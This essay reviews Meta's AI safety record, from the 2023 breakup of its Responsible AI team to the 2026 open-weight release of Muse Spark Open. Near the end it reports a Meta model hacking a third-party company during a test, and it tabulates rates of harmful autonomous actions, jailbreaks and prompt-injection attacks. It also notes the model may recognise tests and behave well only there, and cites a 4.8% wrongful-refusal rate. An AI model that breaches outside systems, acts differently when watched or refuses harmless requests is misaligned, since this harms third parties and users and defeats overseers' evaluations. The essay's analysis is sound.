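On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg announced a return to open models in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The same day, the company released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. But when Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, Meta would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

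Meta released the promised model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which helps it run on two top-end Apple desktop computers. Meta said in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks.

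*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the model card, where Meta explains that the extra training should make the model resist misuse without outside filters. Meta also recommends that developers add their own filters, which responsible developers may do but someone planning an attack will not.

There is little published evidence on the most important question about the release, whether the added training would survive an attacker's attempt to undo it. Meta's launch post mentions "strong safeguards" and says that the model met the release thresholds of the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently a new name for its rules. The post gives no test results, but it refers readers to the model card for details and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The model is designed to be easy to train further, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*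 (2026) announced software support for further training on release day.

Muse Spark 1.2 was presumably at least as capable as the April model, so it probably also rated high risk before safeguards. If it did, Meta must have decided that trained refusals could bring the risk down to moderate without the monitoring that had supported its April decision. Meta may be right, but outsiders need the test results to check. In April Meta promised to update a model's safety report promptly when the model moved from a closed to an open release, but an update published after the weights would be too late for anyone to catch a mistake before the release.

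In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he should not be the sole decision-maker and that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria and review whether each release met them. He meant Meta's own board of directors, which he chairs, and he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect it. Directors may still ask questions that Wang's staff would not, but they could hardly oppose Zuckerberg for long. The launch post for Muse Spark Open does not mention the board, so it is unclear whether the directors reviewed that release.

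### Is concentrated control the greater danger?

In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others discuss. In his essay, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He thinks the same applies to cybersecurity and business, and that many AI systems serving different people would keep each other in check. He considers it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

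The lawyer example works because a court has two opposing sides, and neither gains an advantage if their lawyers are equally good. Cybersecurity is partly similar because defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix flaws. Zuckerberg noted that Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. Biology is different because a superintelligent biologist on someone's laptop does not make that person immune to a disease, and vaccines take time to test and distribute. If a billion people had a capable model and one in 100 million succeeded in using it to start a deadly outbreak, there would be ten outbreaks, however well everyone else behaved.

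Zuckerberg replied to this worry that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control the physical materials and approve treatments faster, and he would change Meta's strategy if harmful examples began to emerge. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a time when few people had the necessary skills, and Meta's testers feared that Muse Spark would lower that barrier. Meta also couldn't recall weights that people had already copied if it changed strategy after harm occurred.

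His argument supports wide access more than open weights, because Meta could give billions of people free access to a hosted assistant. Open weights protect people from Meta by letting them keep using a model if the company raises the price, changes the model's behaviour or cuts them off. This is a real benefit, but it does not give everyone equal power, because running many copies of a large model takes a lot of hardware.

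Zuckerberg acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power and outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive and devote most of it to people's own goals. A few companies would then control the machines, which is the kind of concentration he warns against.

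*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes replies from two critics. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and steer it towards controllable tools. His objection applies to closed models as much as to open ones, so it challenges Zuckerberg's whole plan, not just the release of weights. It also exposes a gap in the plan, because many competing systems keep people safe only if people can control enough of them.

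Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, considered Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" even at his best but agreed with him about open-source AI. Lane said that shared access helps protect voting and benefits systems against AI-assisted hacking. But he thought only Meta would gain if everyone used its models, even fully open ones, and he wanted open-source AI to have support beyond corporate interests. This is a serious objection by Zuckerberg's own standard, because his checks and balances require diversity, and there would be little of it if everyone ran copies of one company's model.

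### What Meta gains from opening and closing models

Open models bring Meta users and influence. Lambert finds that Western open models are used far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. Meta also keeps some control through the licence. According to Lambert's summary, products that use Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses, so the model is not strictly open source. A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Other developers use similar clauses to claim a share of the revenue when large hosting companies resell their models. Meta's conditions also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, though Lambert expects many people to ignore them.

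European law gives Meta less reason to release the weights of its best models. Constantin points out that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act does not cover frontier models.

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that openness cost Meta little no longer holds, because Meta now sells access to its models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its most capable models at the time, which Meta offers through its API and Muse Code. If Meta published their weights, other companies could host them and undercut its prices. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance. Security could mean preventing misuse, but a company protecting its lead might give the same reasons.

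Meta has kept the weights closed without slowing development. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta said it would delay the model's most intensive reasoning mode only briefly, until it had finished additional safety testing. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) called Zuckerberg an accelerationist and argued that Meta's progress had ended any hope of AI companies agreeing to slow down together.

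Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. He ranks Muse Spark Open behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models whose weights were already public. So in October Meta released the weights of a model that trailed existing open models and withheld those of one close to the frontier. A company worried about risk would do this, because a weaker open model adds little danger, but so would a company protecting its most valuable product.

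A model with little potential for harm and good commercial prospects would help separate the two motives for withholding weights, catastrophic risk and revenue. Muse Ember, which Meta calls its smallest and most efficient model, may be one. Meta offers it through the API at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). If Meta keeps the model's weights closed, revenue is a likelier reason than catastrophic risk.

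## Did breaking up the team in 2023 show that safety mattered less to Meta?

Meta broke up RAI in November 2023 and moved its members to other groups. Commentators who saw this as a retreat from safety were partly right. Meta was giving less priority to fairness and other present harms, though the best evidence of this comes from the seventeen months before the break-up, when RAI lost its place in the company and more than a third of its staff. The break-up is little evidence of Meta's attitude to catastrophic risk, because RAI's main publications had never dealt with it. In 2026, people at MSL tested Meta's Muse models for catastrophic risks.

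### A team already in decline

Until mid-2022 RAI belonged to a central AI organisation under Jerome Pesenti. On 2 June Meta (2022) announced that it was splitting up this organisation and giving product groups ownership of their AI systems. It said that central teams' work often failed to travel the "last mile" into products. The teams that worked on recommendations, advertising and user protection therefore moved into product engineering. RAI went to Social Impact, which made tools to help non-profits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. The plan was meant to bring AI staff closer to products, but it put RAI in a group with no obvious role in the ranking and advertising systems whose fairness RAI measured. Pesenti, who had drawn up the plan, left that month.

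In September 2022 Meta closed a separate team with a similar name, Responsible Innovation, which looked for potential harms in new products. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had founded it in 2018, and it had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Meta said most of them would get other roles but did not guarantee everyone a job. The company had just announced its first fall in revenue since going public a decade earlier, and Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink.

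RAI also shrank, from nearly 40 people to about 25, according to the Business Insider report that Benzinga summarised in October 2023. The team was "already-weakened" by the time Meta broke it up, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team*.

The remaining staff spent more of their time on compliance. One insider described the new aim as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti thought the change reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. Compliance can reduce harm, as the housing ads settlement did. But a team that sets its priorities by what the law requires will do little about harms the law does not cover, and in 2023 few laws covered AI.

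Other companies were making similar cuts. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) listed Microsoft's ethics and society team, Twitter's ethical AI team and a unit at Amazon's streaming service Twitch. The downturn explains why Meta was cutting jobs, but not why it chose these particular jobs. Esteban Arcaute, RAI's director, told Bove in March 2023 that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta".

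### Meta's explanation

On 18 November 2023, Meta confirmed that it was breaking up the team. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) reports that most members would join the generative AI group and some would move to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said the company wanted team members closer to the development of its core products, and that they would keep working to prevent harm from AI. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* adds that those in generative AI would continue to support responsible AI efforts across the company.

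There is a good managerial case for breaking up the team. As a central group, RAI could advise product teams but not instruct them. An adviser who finds a bias in a finished model can only ask for a delay, whereas a colleague who helps build the model can change the training data months earlier. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, saw "some logic" in the move and thought ethics staff and engineers would each gain from understanding the other's goals and constraints.

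A fairness specialist on a product team answers to a manager who wants to launch the product. Hao reported in 2021 that Facebook tied pay to engagement and growth, and that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance from above. If that was still true in 2023, specialists who moved into product teams got to know the products better but had less freedom to object. Kompella advises clients to put ethics staff alongside engineers but also to keep a separate layer of oversight for risk, law and compliance. Microsoft did something similar when it closed its ethics and society team but kept an Office of Responsible AI, which set policy for the whole company. Meta mentioned no such office when it dispersed RAI.

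Meta had also given this explanation before. In March 2023 it told Bove that the previous year's reorganisation had integrated RAI's staff more closely with product groups. Eight months later it broke up the team to bring the staff and product groups closer. Perhaps the first attempt had failed, or perhaps the important products had changed, since Meta had begun offering generative AI tools to all its advertisers in October.

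For her 2021 article, Hao asked Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, why he had created a central team instead of giving the work to existing teams. He replied that the company sets up a dedicated team when a field is important, urgent and poorly defined. Product teams take on more as the field matures, he said, "but the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research. By that reasoning, November 2023 was a bad time to close such a team, because generative AI was new to Meta's products and methods for measuring its harms were immature.

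Schroepfer was describing good practice and had promised nothing. By 2023 Andrew Bosworth had replaced him and, according to Benzinga, had directed RAI's move to Social Impact. Yet even the 2022 reorganisation kept some central oversight, because Meta created a group under Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, to evaluate the company's progress in AI. Meta evidently thought somebody should look at progress across the whole company, and for the same reason it could have had somebody look at harm across the whole company.

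Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI work at Northeastern University, suggested two less flattering motives to TechTarget. RAI may have contributed too little revenue, or Meta may have expected compliance with new laws to soon matter more than advice from its own ethics staff. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Bennett was guessing from outside the company, but his second suggestion fits the shift toward compliance that Business Insider had reported a month earlier.

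### Reactions from AI ethics and AI safety

The news came a day after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and received little attention. Two critics of the AI industry discussed it the following Monday on a podcast from the DAIR Institute. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, suspected that Meta had released the news "in order to get buried under the OpenAI turmoil". She also recalled that layoffs about a year earlier had already "gutted" the team.

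Her suspicion about the timing is probably wrong, though Meta may have been glad of the coincidence. The Information, a technology news site, reported the story after seeing an internal post, and Meta then confirmed it. To time the news deliberately, Meta would have had to react within about a day to a dismissal that surprised almost everyone.

Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the more important criticism. She said that scattering such a team across a company with tens of thousands of employees leaves "less of a locus" for political and organisational will. One specialist among hundreds of engineers can raise a problem, but 25 people with a director can publish a method, hire others and take a dispute to senior executives. RAI did publish and hire, but it is less clear how much it gained from its access to executives, since Facebook often turned down proposals that would have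 slowed growth.

Earlier in the episode, the hosts and their guests had discussed LeCun's testimony to a US Senate committee that September, in which he said Meta organised its responsible AI efforts around five pillars, including fairness. Two months later, Meta dispersed the team that specialised in fairness. LeCun's statement was accurate, because the pillars had always described work across the company. But Meta could keep the same public commitments while breaking up the team of specialists behind one of them.

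AI safety writers seem to have said little about the breakup. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) gave it one short paragraph in *AI 39 The Week of OpenAI*, a long newsletter on AI risk. He joked that he had not known Meta had a responsible AI team, and wrote that he did not believe it was "a team worth worrying about". Like Bender, he assumed Meta was trying to bury the story, but he was content to let it. He expected that if critics protested whenever a company closed such a team, companies would avoid creating them or make them harder to identify.

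Silence also lets a company close a team without consequences. Meta had just made its responsible AI work harder to identify by spreading it across the company, and hardly anyone protested. Mowshowitz's indifference is still informative, because he worried about loss of control over advanced AI and saw nothing in RAI's closure that affected it. Hanna cared about present harms and thought the closure mattered. Both can be right if the closure affected work on present harms but not the risk of losing control.

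### Who could stop a launch?

A safety team has real influence if it can delay or prevent a harmful release. RAI's founders hoped for that power but never got it. Fairness testing was still optional when Hao published her article, and the company did not enforce its guidelines on which definition of fairness to use.

Facebook did have a strict test for new models, but it measured engagement. Krishna Gade, an engineering manager for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that engineers tried each model on a small share of users and discarded it if likes, comments and other activity fell too far. This test could pass a model that was unfair to speakers of one language and reject one that reduced outrage. RAI had never been a safeguard on releases, so breaking up the team did not remove one.

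MSL's rules are stronger as written, because they make release depend on residual risk. Fairness testing never became a condition of release in this way while RAI existed. Meta applied the rules to a new danger in July 2026, when it reported that it could no longer rule out a high risk of cyberattacks from Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards. It extended its refusal training and monitoring to hacking, and let a small group of outside users try the model before launch.

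The rules still leave the decision to Meta's executives, and their best-known effect so far is a brief delay to one reasoning mode of Muse Spark 1.3. A clearer test would be whether Meta would hold back a profitable model for months because the model's safeguards were inadequate.

### Staff and published work

The break-up reduced the dedicated team from about 25 people to none, but the number of people doing its work may have fallen by less. In May 2025 Meta reorganised again, splitting a large AI organisation into smaller teams to develop products faster, without cutting jobs, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). A year later the company cut 8,000 jobs while planning to almost double its capital investment from the year before, as NPR reported in *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). It is unclear how many of those jobs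 involved safety or how large MSL's safety teams are. Staff numbers therefore support the case for a decline up to November 2023 but don't show what happened later.

Published work is easier to compare. RAI and its colleagues produced a method for measuring fairness, software tools and more than 20 system cards. The July 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1 is more than 100 pages long and covers all the catastrophic risks in Meta's framework. It lists MSL's Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team and an AI Security Team as authors. Some of its results show a large change within three months.

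| Test | Muse Spark, April 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in simulations where the model acts on its own | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Successful attempts to get round the model's refusals (StrongREJECT) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks using instructions hidden in outside material (AgentDojo) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Score on a test of situational awareness | 29.3 | 55.1 |

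The first three rows suggest that Meta worked hard to fix weaknesses it had found in April. The last two help explain why it needed to, since a model that is better at hacking does more damage when its safeguards fail. The increase in situational awareness also makes the first row harder to interpret, because the newer model may be more likely to recognise a simulation and behave well for that reason. The April model already recognised tests unusually often.

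Andreas Liesenfeld, a guest on the DAIR podcast, thought that an outside institution should do this kind of adversarial testing. Meta now pays for some outside testing. On 5 August 2026, the company disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a test. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta said that Irregular, an independent firm it uses for testing, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full retrospective.

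The breach is evidence of poor containment, but it doesn't show that Meta cares less about safety than its rivals, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in the previous few weeks. It also has no clear connection to the breakup of RAI, because the team's published work did not include containing AI agents.

### Which harms gained priority?

Meta had no visible catastrophic-risk testing in 2023, but by 2026 such testing was a condition of release. Fairness became less prominent, at least in what Meta publishes about its main models. The Muse Spark 1.1 report has no heading that mentions fairness or bias, although it has headings for the model's personality, its views on its own moral status, and interviews about its training. The report's summary gives a single figure, 4.8%, for how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests on one test. RAI would have wanted to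 know whether that figure was the same for every language and dialect.

Meta may do fairness work elsewhere, and a report about catastrophic risk would not necessarily describe it. Its settlement over housing ads bound the company whether or not RAI existed. But specialists who had once published their methods no longer had a team to publish under, which is roughly the loss that Hanna predicted.

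Other present harms have continued to cause Meta trouble, and in early 2026 it lost court cases in New Mexico and California over claims that its platforms had harmed children and young people's mental health, according to NPR. RAI had no mandate to change what the platforms recommended, so its end does not readily explain these defeats. A former Facebook researcher told Hao that his own team had found a related problem years earlier. Users who posted or engaged with melancholy material could slide towards ever more negative posts. The team proposed that, for these users, the ranking system should stop maximising engagement alone, and he remembered asking whether the company should pursue engagement when "somebody is in a vulnerable state of mind". Facebook's spokesperson could find no record of the proposal. The researcher said leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement. Hao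 published his account more than two years before Meta broke up RAI.
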